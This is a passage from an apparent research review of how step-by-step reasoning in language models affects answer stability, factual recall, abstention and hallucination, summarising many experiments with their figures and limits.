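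Thinking lowered the mismatch rate for every model size on TruthfulQA and both math sets. But it raised the rate for four of the six sizes on SimpleQA, the set closest to plain recall.

The SimpleQA result is weaker evidence about recall than it seems, because no model got more than 5% of the original questions right in either mode. Most mismatches must therefore be between a wrong answer and no answer, and thinking changed how often the models declined to answer. Qwen3-32B declined 28.0% of the questions with thinking off and 46.1% with it on, while Qwen3-0.6B went from 90.3% to 38.2%. A model that declines nearly every question, or almost none, has little room to switch between answering and declining when the wording changes. In five of the six model sizes, all but Qwen3-8B, the mismatch rate rose when thinking brought the split between wrong and declined answers closer to even, and fell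 when it moved the split further from even.

TruthfulQA is more informative about answers that a model gets right. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B's majority answer across the paraphrases was wrong for 9.4% of the questions it had answered correctly in their original wording. With thinking on, the figure was 3.7%. The share it answered correctly in every wording rose from 31.9% to 61.5%. Every model except the smallest improved on the first measure.

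This comparison also has a problem, because the two modes cover different numbers of questions. Qwen3-8B's results on TruthfulQA come from 382 questions with thinking off and 262 with it on. Faghih and colleagues had four models grade each answer and accepted a grade only if at least three agreed, including both of the stronger OpenAI graders. Questions probably dropped out when the graders disagreed, since few were lost from the mathematical sets, where a program can compare the numbers. If the dropped questions were the ones with less stable answers, the mismatch rate would have fallen even if thinking had no effect.

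Question counts give a better comparison than percentages. Qwen3-8B got about 122 questions right in every wording with thinking off and 161 with it on, even though fewer questions counted with it on. The number also rose for the four other models above 0.6 billion parameters. Thinking therefore made more of these models' answers reliably right on TruthfulQA. Answering these questions differs somewhat from recalling a date, because a model can sometimes reason its way out of a misconception.

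A good deal of instability remained even with thinking on. Qwen3-32B answered 81.8% of the original TruthfulQA questions correctly, but only 69.8% correctly in every wording. Greedy decoding, which Qwen advises against in thinking mode, may have contributed to the instability.

Faghih and colleagues also tested self-paraphrasing, another kind of prompted writing, in which a model writes several rewordings of the question before it answers. On a subset of SimpleQA, this raised the shares of both right and wrong answers for six of seven models, while GPT-4o gave fewer of both. GPT-3.5 went from 9.2% right and 39.5% wrong to 12.3% right and 68.2% wrong, so its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19% to 15%. GPT-4.1 did better, with 2.4 points more right answers and almost no more wrong ones. For most models, the main effect was that they attempted more questions. The researchers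 don't report whether the rewordings also made the answers more consistent, so this experiment doesn't show that self-paraphrasing fixes the instability.

### The same prompt again

Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured run-to-run agreement instead. In *Benchmarking the Thinking Mode of Multimodal Large Language Models in Clinical Tasks*, they asked two models 1,192 yes-or-no questions about radiology images, such as whether a scan shows an aneurysm. They ran each question three times at a temperature of 0.8 and counted how often all three answers matched.

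With thinking on, this agreement fell from 87.08% to 78.27% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 92.53% to 91.69% for Seed1.5-VL, a model from ByteDance, where several of the researchers work. For Gemini, the number of questions with conflicting answers rose from about 154 to 259. When three yes-or-no answers conflict, two of the three pairs disagree, so the chance that two runs of Gemini would disagree rose from 8.6% to 14.5%.

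Thinking made Gemini's answers more variable but barely changed its accuracy, which rose from 72.12% to 72.93%, so a shift from reliably wrong to reliably right answers can't explain the drop. Gemini also wrote about five times as much as Seed on these questions, averaging 381 thinking tokens against 75. A longer text has more points where random variation can change the answer, but a comparison of two models can't show that length caused the drop. Reading a scan is also a different task from recalling a fact.

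When the prompt supplies the facts, the model doesn't need to recall them. Perez (2026), in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, gave models a short summary of a neighbourhood, with figures such as the number of residents and shops, and asked three questions about it. The last question contained a false claim. For example, the summary for a neighbourhood in Hanoi listed 7,131 residents within a 300-metre walk, but the user said that hardly anyone lived there.

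Perez ran each conversation ten times in each of three cities. A language model then sorted every claim in the answers into one of four groups, depending on whether the claim came from the summary and whether it was right. Perez measured instability as the average standard deviation of the four groups' shares across runs, in percentage points.

| | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.0 | 9.7 |
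| Qwen3-4B | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 3.6 | 3.3 |

A standard deviation from ten runs in each of three cities has a sampling error of roughly 14%, so only the smallest model's change is clearly larger than chance would explain. Perez also used slightly different settings for Qwen3 with and without thinking, as its developer advises. The temperature was 0.6 with thinking and 0.7 without, but the thinking settings also let the model draw from a wider range of tokens.

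The results on the false claims show an effect that is not visible in this average. Perez gave each answer 1 point for rejecting the claim on the evidence of the summary, half a point for hedging and none for accepting it. In Hanoi, Qwen3-14B scored 8.5 out of 10 without thinking and only 2 with it. With thinking on, its answers were usually wrong and varied from run to run, with some rejecting the claim outright and others accepting it completely. The two smallest Qwen3 models, however, resisted the false claims more often with thinking on.

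The models in Hong and Perez's experiments had learned to reason in training. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, instead tested a prompt. 38 models answered 60 graduate-level economics problems five times each at temperature 0, with and without a sentence asking for a complete explanation. Adding that sentence raised accuracy from 55.2% to 62.2%. Akimitsu scores consistency as (5 − a) ÷ 5, where a is the number of times the answer changes over the five runs. The average score rose from 0.860 to 0.878, which means the average number of changes fell from 0.70 to 0.61.

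The effect of writing out the reasoning may be larger than these figures suggest, because 61% of the answers included an explanation even when the prompt didn't ask for one. The 38 models also include some that reason by default. Akimitsu found that when a problem contained an irrelevant passage, models without a reasoning mode tended to repeat the same wrong answer, while reasoning models gave varying answers. Greater stability was therefore no advantage in this case. These are multi-step problems, though, so the results apply to single facts only by analogy.

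### Trained to reason, or only told to

The table lists these results alongside those of Yu and colleagues. "Trained" means the model learned to reason during training and used its thinking mode, and "prompted" means the prompt included an instruction to reason.

| Study | Models | Reasoning | What counts as stable | Temperature | Effect of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Prompted | Right in all four wordings | Greedy | Less stable |
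| Yu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Trained | Right in all four wordings | Greedy | Less stable |
| Calderon and colleagues | Gemma 3 (4B, 12B, 27B) | Prompted | Right in most of eight runs | 1 | Less stable |
| Calderon and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Prompted | Right in most of eight runs | 1 | Slightly more stable |
| Calderon and colleagues | Six Gemini and GPT-5 models | Trained | Right in most of eight runs | 1 | More stable |
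| Faghih and colleagues, SimpleQA | Six sizes of Qwen3 | Trained | Same result when reworded | Greedy | Less stable in four sizes |
| Faghih and colleagues, TruthfulQA | Six sizes of Qwen3 | Trained | Same result when reworded | Greedy | More stable in all six |
| Hong and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Trained | Same answer in three runs | 0.8 | Less stable |
| Hong and colleagues | Seed1.5-VL | Trained | Same answer in three runs | 0.8 | Slightly less stable |
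| Perez | Qwen3 (four sizes), Gemma 4 12B | Trained | Similar claims in ten runs | 0.6–1.0 | Less stable at 1.7B, otherwise little change |
| Akimitsu | 38 models | Prompted, some also trained | Few changes over five runs | 0 | Slightly more stable |

Temperature doesn't explain the mixed results. At temperatures of both 0 and 1, step-by-step reasoning made answers more stable in some experiments and less stable in others.

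Differences in training explain the results somewhat better. Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-7B became less stable and the Gemini and GPT-5 models did not, as expected if prompted reasoning, rather than trained reasoning, lowers stability. This explanation also fits Meincke and colleagues' finding that the instruction made answers more variable in models that don't reason by default. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the benefit to recall may depend on training for reasoning, and that a prompt alone may not produce it. They call the pattern suggestive but not conclusive, because their model families also differ in size, training data and much else.

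GPT-4.1 is the clearest exception among the prompted models. Its answers became slightly more stable with the same kind of prompt, the same questions and the same temperature as Gemma 3. It also got far more of the facts right to begin with, 66.1% against 36.8% for the largest Gemma, so a model's knowledge may matter as much as its training. Akimitsu's result supports the same conclusion but is weaker evidence, because some of those 38 models reason without being prompted to.

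Training a model for reasoning doesn't guarantee steadier answers, and more of the exceptions are among the models with this training. Qwen3-8B's atomic stability fell in thinking mode in the test by Yu and colleagues, and most sizes of Qwen3 became less consistent on SimpleQA. Greedy decoding could explain both results, but not those for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Hong and colleagues ran with ordinary random sampling. Calderon and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, and they don't name it among the six models whose whole curve rises.

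### Whether the steps add right answers

The effect of reasoning on stability is more closely related to its effect on accuracy than to training. Faghih and colleagues tested Qwen3 models of six sizes on four test sets with thinking off and on, which gives 24 comparisons. In 16 of them, thinking raised accuracy on the original questions by more than one point, and the mismatch rate fell in all 16. In the other eight, accuracy barely changed or fell, and the mismatch rate rose in four and fell in four.

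The other experiments fit this pattern. Thinking left accuracy on the radiology questions almost unchanged and made the answers less stable. In the neighbourhood test, the share of claims that correctly used the summary changed by at most 2.5 points, and stability stayed about the same or got worse. Akimitsu's request for an explanation raised accuracy by seven points and slightly improved stability.

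Step-by-step reasoning can make answers more stable by making them right more often, since two runs that are both right must agree. When it doesn't improve accuracy, nothing offsets the variation that writing out a long chain of reasoning can introduce.

This would also explain why Yu and colleagues found a loss when others found gains. Their test uses famous dates, and Qwen2.5-7B already answered about 90% of the single-fact questions correctly with brief reasoning. If a model already gets the year of the moon landing right, longer reasoning can only leave the answer unchanged or make it wrong. Many of the Wikipedia facts were much harder to recall, so GPT-5 had far more room to improve. If so, longer reasoning could make the same model more stable on obscure facts and less stable on familiar ones.

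This is only a hypothesis, since it comes from the same results that it explains.

The idea that accuracy gains determine whether reasoning makes answers more stable still needs a test on new data. Calderon and colleagues already have most of what they need, since they collected eight answers to each question with reasoning and eight without. They could take the questions that a model gets right all eight times without reasoning and count how many it still gets right every time with reasoning. To isolate the effect of training, someone could run the same test on Llama 3.3 70B and on the version of it that DeepSeek retrained on reasoning texts.

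## Why can written steps both recover a fact and change an answer?

Everything a model writes before its answer becomes part of the input for each token that follows. A correct intermediate fact can therefore lead the model to an answer it would otherwise miss, while a wrong one can change the answer it would have given. Researchers have tested several parts of this explanation separately, and the evidence that written steps help recall is stronger than the evidence about how they disrupt it.

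### The second lookup follows the bridge

Yang and colleagues suspected that written steps help with chained questions mainly because they put the bridge entity into the text. To test this, they told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to think step by step only internally and to identify the bridge entity as it did so. Its score stayed low, at 6.1%. When Claude wrote out its steps and still failed, it had named the wrong bridge entity in 96.0% of cases.

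The internal-thinking test doesn't isolate the bridge, because Claude wrote no extra tokens and so lost any benefit of extra computation along with the written name. Shi's experiments separate the two by changing the bridge without adding text. In an unedited Qwen2.5-7B, Shi also replaced the right country's internal state at the bridge with a different country's. The model should then name the wrong country's head of state when asked. On such questions, it gave the answer that fitted the substituted entity 68% of the time, more often than it answered correctly from its own facts (51%).

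Conversely, in models that had learned a new fact with Shi's correction, putting the old entity back at the bridge cut correct answers from 51–53% to 12–31%. So the second lookup uses whichever entity is at the bridge, even if it is wrong. A written name should have the same effect, but this is an inference, because Shi changed internal states rather than words.

### Asking a hundred times

Single facts have no bridge, so something else must explain why reasoning helps models recall them. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning off and on. They used 2,000 closed-book questions, 1,000 from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which fills in templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?" They sampled up to 100 answers to each question.

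Their measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k answers is right. If c of n sampled answers to a question are right, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. The score for a test set is the average over its questions. For a question with two right answers in 100, pass@1 is 2%, pass@10 is 19% and pass@50 is 75%.

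Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both sets, and nearly doubled some values for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified. Splitting questions into parts can't explain much of the improvement, since 903 of the 1,000 SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one hop. The gain was no larger on the more complex questions, although there were too few to compare precisely.

Calderon and colleagues also attribute most of the benefit to recall. In their tests, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that reasoning models appeared to have stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with at most about 20% of the facts the models hadn't stored.

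At high k, pass@k measures whether a model finds a fact at least sometimes, which Calderon and colleagues call availability. It doesn't measure robustness, so a higher score doesn't mean that answers have become more stable.

### "Let me think."

One possible explanation is that the model benefits only from the extra computation it does while producing tokens, regardless of their content. Gekhman and colleagues tested this by replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length as the original, and then having the model answer.

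With meaningless filler instead of reasoning, the model's accuracy on a single answer rose from 20.6% with reasoning off to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. With real reasoning, it scored 27.9% and 56.9% on slightly smaller selections of the same questions. Filler therefore provided most of the benefit when the model answered once. The gap between filler and real reasoning was larger when the model had many attempts, and no amount of filler fully closed it.

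The model might also have done better because it was in thinking mode, which its training may have favoured. To check, the researchers inserted "Let me think." only once. This helped less than repeating it, so length matters. But on SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit increased up to about 2,048 tokens of filler, then declined at 4,096 and beyond.

One of their examples asks for the year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. The model answered 2019 with reasoning off and 2018, the correct year, with reasoning on, although it did little except restate the question and plan a search. It also answered 2018 when given long filler, but gave a wrong year with a single "Let me think."

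This may not apply to every model that follows a step-by-step prompt. Gekhman and colleagues note that early studies of filler text found no benefit, and that later ones had to train models to use it. A model trained to reason may have learned to compute during its reasoning tokens in a way that a model like Gemma 3, which only follows an instruction, has not. That could help explain why Calderon and colleagues found more reliable recall in models trained to reason, but nobody has run the filler test on both kinds of model.

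### The first nine kings of Nepal

The content of the reasoning also matters. The reasoning texts seldom contained a derivation, but they often mentioned related facts. With reasoning off, Gemini 2.5 Flash named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues call this factual priming, by analogy with how thinking of one concept helps people recall related ones.

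To test this, they had another model extract the facts from each reasoning text. They removed facts that repeated the question or linked it to either the correct answer or the answer the model had given. They then gave Gemini the remaining facts, either in the prompt with reasoning off or in place of its reasoning. As a control, they used meaningless text of the same length.

The facts worked better than the control in both cases. Even with reasoning off, the short list recovered most of the gain in pass@k. On EntityQuestions, replacing the reasoning with the list worked as well as the much longer full text. In the Nepal example, the list without its tenth entry was enough for the model to name Birendra, while the control text led it to name the seventh king.

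Part of this benefit came from the answer appearing in the list. The filter removed statements such as "Birendra was the tenth king" but kept other facts that mentioned Birendra, which could have suggested the name. When the researchers removed every fact that contained the answer, the list helped less, but still considerably more than the control. These results are good evidence for priming, at least for this one model.

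### When the model invents a fact

The facts in a reasoning text come from the same unreliable memory as the answer. Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini with web search to check each extracted fact, then compared texts whose facts were all correct with texts that contained at least one false fact.

| Facts in the reasoning text | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 41.4% right answers | 71.1% right answers |
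| At least one false | 26.4% right answers | 32.2% right answers |

Much of this gap could reflect the questions rather than the false facts. A model with little information about an obscure author will both state more false facts and answer less accurately. The researchers therefore compared text containing false facts with text containing correct ones within each question, using questions with at least ten of each. They plotted the success rate after false facts against the rate after correct ones and fitted a line. The slope would be 1 if false facts made no difference, but it was 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions.

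This evidence is weaker than it looks because some of the rates on the horizontal axis come from as few as ten texts, and chance error in those rates flattens a fitted line even when there is no effect.

Another of their results suggests that the effect within a question is modest. Picking at random among the texts that state any facts gives an expected accuracy of 30.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and 58.4% on EntityQuestions. Picking only among those whose facts are all correct raises it to 31.3% and 59.8%. These gains of 1.1 and 1.4 points are bound to be smaller than the gaps in the table, because the first group includes the second. But the table's gaps are 15 and 39 points, so the difficulty of the questions probably accounts for most of them.

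Also, no one inserted the false facts, so an earlier error in the text could have produced both the invented fact and the wrong answer. Shi's substitutions are better evidence that a wrong intermediate entity causes a wrong answer, but they apply only to chained questions.

### A constructed example: the Suez Canal

If reasoning can prime a model with either a helpful or a misleading fact, its answer will depend on which one it happens to write. Let q be the question, c a possible reasoning text and a an answer. The probability of the answer is then an average over all the texts the model might write:

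P(a given q) = the sum over all c of P(c given q) × P(a given q and c)

A new wording can change the answer by changing which texts are likely, even if the model's knowledge stays the same.

This example and its probabilities are invented. When a model answers directly, it gives the correct year for the opening of the Suez Canal, 1869, 70% of the time however the question is worded, and otherwise says 1871. When it reasons, it first recalls one of two things. If it writes that construction began in 1859 and took ten years, it then answers 1869 in 98% of cases. If it writes that Verdi composed *Aida* for the opening and that the opera premiered in Cairo in 1871, it then answers 1869 in only 30% of cases. The premiere date is right, but the link to the canal's opening is a popular myth.

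| Question | Recalls construction | Recalls *Aida* | Answers 1869 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In what year did the Suez Canal open?" | 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 30% = 91% |
| "In what year did Egypt celebrate the opening of the Suez Canal?" | 50% | 50% | 0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 30% = 64% |

Average accuracy over the two wordings rises from 70% to about 78%, but the answer now depends on the wording.

Greedy decoding doesn't remove this dependence. A direct answer would be 1869 in both wordings, because 70% beats 30%. With reasoning, the first wording still leads to 1869. In the second, the two openings are equally probable, so a tiny change could decide which one the model writes. If it writes about *Aida*, the most probable answer is 1871. A change too small to affect the direct answer can therefore still change the reasoned one, by changing which opening is most probable.

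### Restarting from the middle

Restarting a model partway through its reasoning shows how much the text so far determines the answer. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, cut reasoning texts at many points and let the model continue 128 times from each. The share of continuations that reach the correct answer estimates the chance of success from that point.

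Their main test used 30 problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. They kept only texts that had reached the right answer, on problems that the model didn't always solve. They prove that the chance of success, averaged over such texts, can't fall as the reasoning goes on. In individual texts, however, it often fell, dropping sharply at some point in 9.5% of the successful texts from Qwen2.5-7B, 18% of those from Qwen3-32B and 40% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B tried an inequality that didn't suit the problem, then abandoned it and found the solution, but many other continuations from the same point failed.

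A model can also settle on a wrong answer early. Bachmann and colleagues measured how many continuations from each point in a text ended in the same answer as the original, right or wrong. They found that correct answers weren't always more firmly fixed than wrong ones, but they show this with individual curves and don't count how often it happens.

*The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) describes a case from multiple-choice questions about images. Before any reasoning, the model gave the correct option a probability of 0.285 and the wrong one 0.268. After a quarter of the reasoning text, the wrong option was ahead, and it stayed ahead to the end.

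Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, ran a similar test on 16 open models with mathematics and science questions, using 16 continuations from each point. They distinguish three kinds of wrong answer: those where the correct answer never led, those where it led at first and then lost the lead ("escape"), and those where it took the lead partway and lost it again ("failed rescue").

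They also measured how far into a text the model settled on an answer. About 64% of the variance in this measure was within a single model and test set, and the rest was between models and test sets. The researchers sampled only one original text per question, so the 64% includes differences between questions and does not measure how much repeated runs differ.

### Models mostly keep a right answer

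Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, measured how often further reasoning leads a model to change a correct answer. They stopped DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B at regular intervals during MATH-500 problems and made it answer immediately. It answered correctly at 379 of these points. They then let it continue reasoning four separate times from each of those points.

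Continuing to reason lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 2.2 to 5.2). At 348 of the points from which the model continued, all four continuations kept the right answer. Most of the losses came from a few problems, which fits the idea that further reasoning is more likely to change some answers than others.

The model could even recover from a planted error. At 90 of the points, Zhou and colleagues inserted a sentence saying that the model had made a mistake and giving a wrong number as the correct answer. When the model had to answer immediately, it was right only 32.2% of the time and usually repeated the wrong number. When it could keep reasoning, it was right 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the planted sentence.

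A wrong date may be harder for a model to correct than a wrong number in a calculation. The model can redo a calculation and find that the planted number doesn't fit, but it can't derive the year the Suez Canal opened. It can only recall the year again, with the wrong one already in the text. This difference is plausible, but Zhou and colleagues tested only mathematics.

### A tie between "know" and "have"

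Even with the same prompt and greedy decoding, two runs can part ways because of rounding. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, a study also published as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, traced how this happens. Models commonly compute in a 16-bit number format called BF16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Anything in between has to round up or down, so the order of addition matters:

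(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 1.0043, which rounds to 1.0078

(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 = 1, because each addition rounds back down to 1

The order varies with the hardware and with how many requests run together, which on a shared server can depend on what other users are doing.

Such an error matters only when two tokens are almost equally probable. In one of the researchers' examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another. Greedy decoding therefore picked a different word in each run, and each run then continued from its own text.

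Yuan and colleagues ran four models under 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH-500, the texts diverged on over 90% of problems in BF16, compared with 2.2% in the more precise 32-bit format, FP32. Overall accuracy still varied little, with a standard deviation of about one point. On AIME 2024, the standard deviation was 9.15 points in BF16 and zero in FP32. That test has 30 problems, so 9.15 points is fewer than three problems.

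Near-ties are more likely to occur in longer texts, which may be why reasoning models vary most. But rounding probably explains little of the loss of stability in the experiment with 79 dated facts. Yuan and colleagues also tested the model used in that experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found that its accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of only 0.8 to 1.7 points on three tests.

### Nobody has traced the loss of consistency

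No published study appears to have traced a fall in paraphrase consistency to any of these causes. The restarting experiments used one wording per question, and most of the questions were mathematical. The studies that reworded questions recorded whether the answer changed, but not where the written reasoning began to differ.

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each gave the same verdict on both wordings of all ten moral scenarios without thinking, and of nine with it. A difference of one scenario per model could easily be chance, and the result doesn't show what in the reasoning changed the verdict.

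A direct test would be to take two wordings that lead to different answers and swap the facts written under each. If the answers swapped as well, the facts would be the cause. If they didn't, the wording or the rest of the text would be the more likely explanation.

Yu and colleagues could run this test on the dates that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct no longer recalled reliably under the step-by-step prompt. They sorted 251 failures on composed questions into types, such as putting events in the wrong order, but reported no similar analysis of the single facts. One possible cause is the prompt's instruction to combine facts. A question about one date has nothing to combine, so the instruction may have led the model to bring in other events and their dates, as with *Aida* in the invented example.

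## What else changes when a model reasons at greater length?

Reasoning can change a right answer to a wrong one, and it can also lead a model to answer when it would otherwise have said "I don't know". Accuracy scores count wrong answers and abstentions the same way, so accuracy can stay level while the model makes more errors. Longer reasoning can also make errors harder to detect, and the written steps may not be what produced the answer.

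### "I am fairly sure it's 2005"

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) made 14 reasoning models think for longer about closed-book questions. They used 800 questions from SimpleQA, 600 from FACTS Parametric and 824 from FRAMES. The FACTS Parametric questions resemble search-engine queries, while the FRAMES questions often require linking several facts ("What Pink Floyd album came out the year Pablo Picasso died?"). If a model had a setting for reasoning effort or thinking tokens, they raised it. For the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, they added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop thinking.

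Most models received a prompt with an instruction to answer only when sure and otherwise to reply "I don't know". GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer over 80% of the questions under that instruction, so they received a prompt without it.

More reasoning did not consistently raise accuracy. o4-mini used over eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest effort as at its lowest, but its accuracy barely changed on any of the three sets. GPT-5 gained a few points on FRAMES between low and medium effort but did not improve further at high effort. The two Gemini 2.5 models gained over six points on SimpleQA when their token limit rose from 256 to 1,024, mainly because they often reached the lower limit before finishing.

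The share of questions answered wrongly changed more. The table shows the approximate change on SimpleQA, in percentage points, for the seven models with a clear trend. The other seven showed no consistent trend.

| Model | Change in wrong answers with more reasoning |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +25 |
| GPT-5 mini | +15 |
| o3-mini | +12 |
| GPT-5 | +9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +5 |
| Grok-3 mini | −4 |
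| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | −12 |

A model can give more wrong answers without knowing any less, because

share wrong = share attempted × share wrong among those attempted.

Zhao and colleagues compared answers to the same questions at two levels of reasoning effort and found that most of the change came from whether the models answered or declined. On SimpleQA, 95.0% of gpt-oss-20b's new errors were on questions it had declined at low effort. When Grok-3 mini stopped giving a wrong answer, it declined the question in 93.1% of cases and answered correctly in 6.9%.

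Longer reasoning can turn an abstention into an error, as one example from gpt-oss-20b shows. Asked when AAAI, a scientific society for AI, had recognised a certain researcher, the model declined to answer at low effort. At high effort, it went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", made up supporting details, and gave the wrong year. Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias. As further evidence, they report that wrong answers first appeared 45.7% of the way through the reasoning text at low effort, but 17.2% of the way through at high effort.

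That comparison is misleading because the high-effort texts were more than eight times as long on average. A point 17.2% of the way through a text eight times as long is about three times as many tokens from the start as the corresponding point in the shorter texts, so the wrong answers probably appeared after more tokens, not fewer. The single example is still persuasive, and *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) describes something similar in Qwen3, where thinking recovered some missed trivia answers and overturned some correct ones.

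### What extra thinking can't supply

Zhao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the flat accuracy. Nothing that a fixed model writes to itself can add information about the answer beyond what training left in it. If a question has m equally likely answers, and I is the information the model holds about the right one, a standard result called Fano's inequality gives

chance of failing to answer correctly ≥ 1 − (I + log 2) ÷ log m

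If a person's birthday left no trace in the training data, I is 0 and m is 365, so a model asked for it must fail at least 88% of the time, however long it reasons. This bound is loose, because a pure guess would fail 99.7% of the time. Abstentions count as failures, so we can't predict from the formula alone whether wrong answers will increase.

It is also weak when the model has stored the fact but can't easily recall it, and Calderon and colleagues found many such facts. That may be why switching reasoning on helped GPT-5 so much more than lengthening it. With almost no reasoning, GPT-5 got 20.1% of the SimpleQA questions right and 24.5% wrong. At low effort, with an average of 477 reasoning tokens, it got 41.4% right and 14.9% wrong.

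The effect of longer reasoning also depends on whether the model can look up new information. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini 200 hard research questions and a search tool, and more reasoning raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than ten percentage points.

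Using extra computation for separate attempts can also make a model more cautious. Taking a majority vote over up to 15 answers reduced wrong answers for all five models tested, by 8 points for GPT-5 mini. Accuracy rose little or not at all for most models, because the winning reply was usually "I don't know".

Error rates for newer models also stay mostly flat as reasoning effort increases. *HalluHard* (2026) found that reasoning models made fewer false claims than non-reasoning ones, but that more effort did not consistently reduce them further. *HalluWorld* (2026) tested models on a simulated grid world, where GPT-5.5's error rate was between 4.8% and 5.0% at every setting from no reasoning to high. Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate rose from 7.2% without thinking to 8.1% at maximum effort, with a larger increase on questions about causes, from 19.7% to 27.1%.

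The leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 test of factual recall, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 68% accuracy with maximum effort and 67% one setting lower. These scores are from the top two settings, so they don't show what the model gains from its first few hundred tokens of thought.

### Questions that have no answer

SimpleQA questions all have answers, so a model that abstains misses a chance to answer correctly. For some other questions, abstaining is the right response. For example, if a vet prescribes 5 mg of a drug per kilogram, nobody can say how much to give a dog without knowing its weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects over 35,000 unanswerable questions, including ones with false premises and mathematics problems with necessary information removed.

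One study compared two models with versions retrained to reason, including Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek's retrained version of it. The retraining reduced abstention on unanswerable questions by an average of 24%, even in mathematics, where the retrained models often invented the missing information. Giving the other retrained model, s1.1, more thinking tokens raised its accuracy on answerable questions but did not improve its abstention and sometimes worsened it. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

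The written reasoning of these models contained more expressions of doubt than their final answers did. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar mismatch in reasoning models, whose internal states carried information about whether a problem was solvable even when the models didn't abstain. The models therefore seem to have trouble acting on doubt by declining to answer. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training which rewards only correct final answers teaches models to commit to one. In a series of models saved at successive training stages, abstention did fall after the stage that used such rewards. A system prompt describing when to abstain restored some of it.

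In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked models about invented terms and events, such as the "Battle for Wagner", where any answer except an abstention is false. Reasoning models often gave more of these false answers than smaller general-purpose models, but so did larger models and models specialised in a field such as medicine.

In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 sources and found no comparison under matched conditions that establishes that better reasoning makes models less truthful. Matching matters because other differences between models could explain the result. For example, the retrained models in *AbstentionBench* abstained less often after extra training on reasoning texts, but the cause could be the content of those texts rather than reasoning itself. Few of the problems in them may have been unanswerable.

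### A confident wrong answer

Users who can't check an answer might want a warning when it is doubtful. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, tested whether such warnings still work with step-by-step prompting. In one example, a model said that the Earth is closest to the Sun "during the summer" (it is closest in early January). The model made this mistake with and without written steps, but a detector rated the answer highly suspicious without the steps and only average with them.

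In a first experiment, the researchers used the probability of the chosen option to separate right answers from wrong ones on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. They measured the separation by AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked right answer gets a higher probability than a randomly picked wrong one, so 50% is no better than chance.

| | Accuracy, direct → steps | AUROC, direct → steps |
|---|---|---|
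| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.8% → 91.6% | 80.0% → 76.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54.6% → 77.4% | 71.8% → 64.2% |

Both models became more accurate, but their confidence became less informative. This is probably because the model chooses its final option after writing a text that already argues for it. The probability it assigns to that option then reflects how well the option fits the text, so a wrong option can get a high probability when the text is also wrong.

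Some of the loss may come from selection, as in the experiment with 79 dated facts. Written steps correct some of the errors, and a detector may have missed the remaining ones under either prompt. Cheng and colleagues found that models assigned much higher probabilities to their remaining wrong answers when they wrote out steps, but the direct prompt produced a different and larger set of wrong answers.

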